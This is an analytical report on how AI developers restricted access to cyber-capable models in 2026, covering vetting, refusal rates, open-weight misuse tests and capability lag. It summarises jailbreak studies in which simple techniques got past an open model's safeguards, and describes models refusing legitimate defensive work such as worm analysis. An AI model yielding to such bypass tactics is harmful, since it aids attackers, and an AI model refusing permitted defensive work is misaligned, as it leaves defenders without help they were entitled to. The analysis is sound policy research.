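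Vetting a person doesn't help if someone steals that person's login. Google and Anthropic's higher tiers require login methods that resist phishing, and OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. Anthropic also makes members replace the keys their programs use to reach the model at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

Even so, a large programme is likely to have some misuse. Suppose 650 organisations each gave access to 20 people, and each account had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being misused within a year. The chance of at least one such case would be about 73%. The damage would be smaller than if someone stole the model itself, because the company could close the account once it noticed the misuse.

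Companies can avoid some of this risk by giving defenders a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the restricted model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. The arrangement resembles Zhuo and colleagues' closed range, and its results could also be useful to someone who stole them.

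### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders complained about refusals throughout the year. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. AppSec Santa (2026) gives a first-hand example from the analysis of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that targeted users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code refused to help explain part of the worm and pointed the analyst to the verification programme. Defense Access now covers such work, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is quick for planned work but slow for someone whose computers are already infected.

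On OpenAI's set of sensitive requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 95% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. These scores measure how often a model responds, which depends mainly on its willingness to do so. A model could score 100% by answering every request with an exploit that didn't work. Sol's low score reflects refusals more than a lack of skill, since it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench.

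Blue removed the filters around Sol but left its training unchanged, and Sol's two scores differed by only half a point. If the filters had been the main obstacle, Sol's score would have risen sharply. Sol's training was therefore enough to block almost all of these requests, and a vetted defender gained almost nothing from Blue.

OpenAI tested Sol on requests of the most sensitive kind, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits, so the 98% refusal rate does not apply to defenders' work as a whole. Sol's standard version could still review code, and Anthropic likewise says that nobody needs its verification programme to patch known problems or sort through security alerts.

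When a model is made more willing, stopping criminals depends less on its refusals and more on the identity check. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a program that gets round the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and reads a browser's login data, and it did not specify whose Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol refused with or without Blue. Because the same answer would be useful to a thief, complying is reasonable only if OpenAI has given access to the right people.

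### Independent testers and open-source maintainers

The developer Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives defenders a head start. But he objects that the programmes give it to companies that can afford the compliance work, while the independent maintainers whose software those companies use are left to deal with the reports that the models produce.

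The complaint is only partly right about Anthropic, which lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. They can use it to check whether a reported flaw is real, work that has been swamping projects such as curl. OpenAI admits individuals to Blue but not to Red, so individuals can't use its cyber models. Fairwind takes applications through Google Cloud's account teams, which volunteers are unlikely to use.

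Testers who work alone have a harder time getting access. If the library's tester were self-employed, she could not get Red Team Access as an individual. She would have to apply as a firm and show, for example, that the firm had recently received public credit for finding a flaw. Without that or another recognised credential, she would need a business at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic would then have to approve her work for clients separately. These requirements would keep out many criminals but also a competent newcomer, and Saxe's argument for wide access relies partly on newcomers finding good uses for the models.

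Anthropic has also promised $35 million in model credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's Linux campaign cost $1.2 million in model use, so the credits would cover about 29 campaigns at that price. But credits don't pay volunteers for their time, and maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could fix the flaws. The credits will help most if they are used to check reports and test patches.

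### Open-weight models

No programme of this kind applies to a model that anyone can download. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 misuse prompts to six models, some open and some closed. People wrote the prompts, using 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. Another language model judged each answer and counted it as a violation if it helped with an attack and was specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the two best.

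The results are good evidence that closed models resist misuse better than open ones, but they don't measure how much real attackers could get from either kind. Each prompt was a single message, whereas an attacker can hold a long conversation. At a 1% violation rate, someone who sent 100 independently worded requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. On a closed model, the refusals could alert the company. On an open one, nobody would notice, and the attacker could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so 44% probably understates what a determined attacker can get from it. The percentages also don't count legitimate requests that a model wrongly refused, which Scale AI also treats as failures, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

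Anthropic reached a similar result with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

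Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, the earlier GLM-5.2, during the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a company with Hugging Face's expertise can use a new model at once, while a hospital has to wait for someone to build it into a product.

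### Theft, distillation and independent training

Others can acquire a model's attack skills even if its developer keeps the model closed. The most direct way is to steal the parameters, which would give the thief all the model's abilities without the filters or monitoring. Running a large model takes powerful computers, so a state could use a stolen copy more easily than a petty criminal could. If a state kept the copy to itself, one dangerous attacker would gain the skills at once, but they would not necessarily spread further.

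A competitor can distill a strong model without breaking in, by buying access and training its own model on the answers. Refusals and filters limit how many exploits the competitor can collect. But Anthropic's models became better at attack without deliberate security training, which suggests that a competitor who collected only ordinary programming answers might still gain some attacking skill. To prevent this, the company selling access would have to detect customers who collect answers to harmless requests in bulk, which is a different task from detecting criminals.

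Developers can train their own models to attack and defend computer systems without access to a closed model. Xiaomi trained its open-weight MiMo-V2.6 partly on real software flaws, and other developers may produce the same skills as a by-product of other training. Even effective access controls at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't prevent this independent training, which is the main reason to expect the skills to keep spreading.

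Open release has had the widest reach of these routes so far, because everyone gets the model at once and nobody can recall it. Theft would be the fastest, since it could give an attacker the newest model on the day it was finished. Protecting the parameters matters a lot even if rivals will catch up, because without that protection the developer may have no head start to give defenders.

### Government limits on release

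The US government also influenced who got new models in 2026. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its strongest models for a few weeks. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to 20 government-approved partners, The Next Web reports. Under a voluntary scheme, Google gave the government access to Argon before its wider release.

That scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones. It therefore applied most to models that already had refusals, filters and monitoring, and left out models that had permanently lost them. Covering open models would be difficult because Z.ai is a Chinese company and a US rule can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Government review can still delay the release of a dangerous American model and help decide which defenders use it first.

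### How much time the limits buy

Access limits have not prevented attacking skill from spreading. They do buy time, and researchers can estimate how much by asking how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from Epoch AI, have both done so:

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Time behind the closed frontier |
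|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, an index of cyber skill | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI considers its result on simulated networks weaker evidence because the networks were few and had no active defenders. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. The estimates are close enough to suggest that open models lag by about half a year. By Epoch AI's measure of general ability, they were only four months behind on average in 2026, so attacking skill may take somewhat longer to copy than other skills.

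A lag of this length still leaves open models considerably less capable than closed ones. In February, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model could, and one with a seven-month lead could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. The newest closed models were improving faster than that.

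Limiting access to a new closed model can normally delay attackers by at most the lag, the time it takes an open model to catch up. Leaks and stolen accounts shorten the delay. It could grow only if the limits also slowed down the open models, for example by making distillation harder.

GLM-5.3 allows a check on this estimate. In June Anthropic expected skill like that of Mythos Preview to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. By late September Fasano and colleagues had concluded that such models already existed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate suggests a longer wait. On his index, GLM-5.3 had by August reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos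 Preview. The two views are compatible if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview can, but less reliably.

Many defenders got much less than those four or five months. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview from April, but Anthropic did not add Mythos models to its verification programme until October 6, over a month after the open model GLM-5.3 came out. Independent maintainers who wanted Anthropic's strongest security model therefore had no head start over criminals using GLM-5.3, though vetted users could use some Opus models with fewer blocks in the meantime.

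Half a year is also short compared with the time repairs take. Maintainers had released patches for only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. A published patch can help attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws and built attacks that succeeded against six recent releases. A defender with exclusive access to a stronger model may find a flaw first, but publishing the fix lets someone with a weaker open model find it too.

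The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that it is a disaster when defenders lose their head start. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) stands by most of his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more break-ins but not a new kind of danger. He also notes that even the Firefox attack would work only if the victim visited the attacker's page. He had seen little change in the first month after GLM-5.3 came out, but a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made him less sure. Neither observation settles the matter, because attackers need time to adopt a model and disclosures partly reflect defenders' own searches.

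The next test will be Astra, which is far more capable than Mythos Preview was in April. An open-weight model of similar skill would appear between January and April 2027 if it follows Astra's September release by four to seven months. AISI warns that open models may take longer than before to match the jumps of 2026, so the date could be later. Defenders who plan their repairs around a later date would be taking a risk, because the one comparable forecast, Anthropic's in June, predicted slower progress than occurred.
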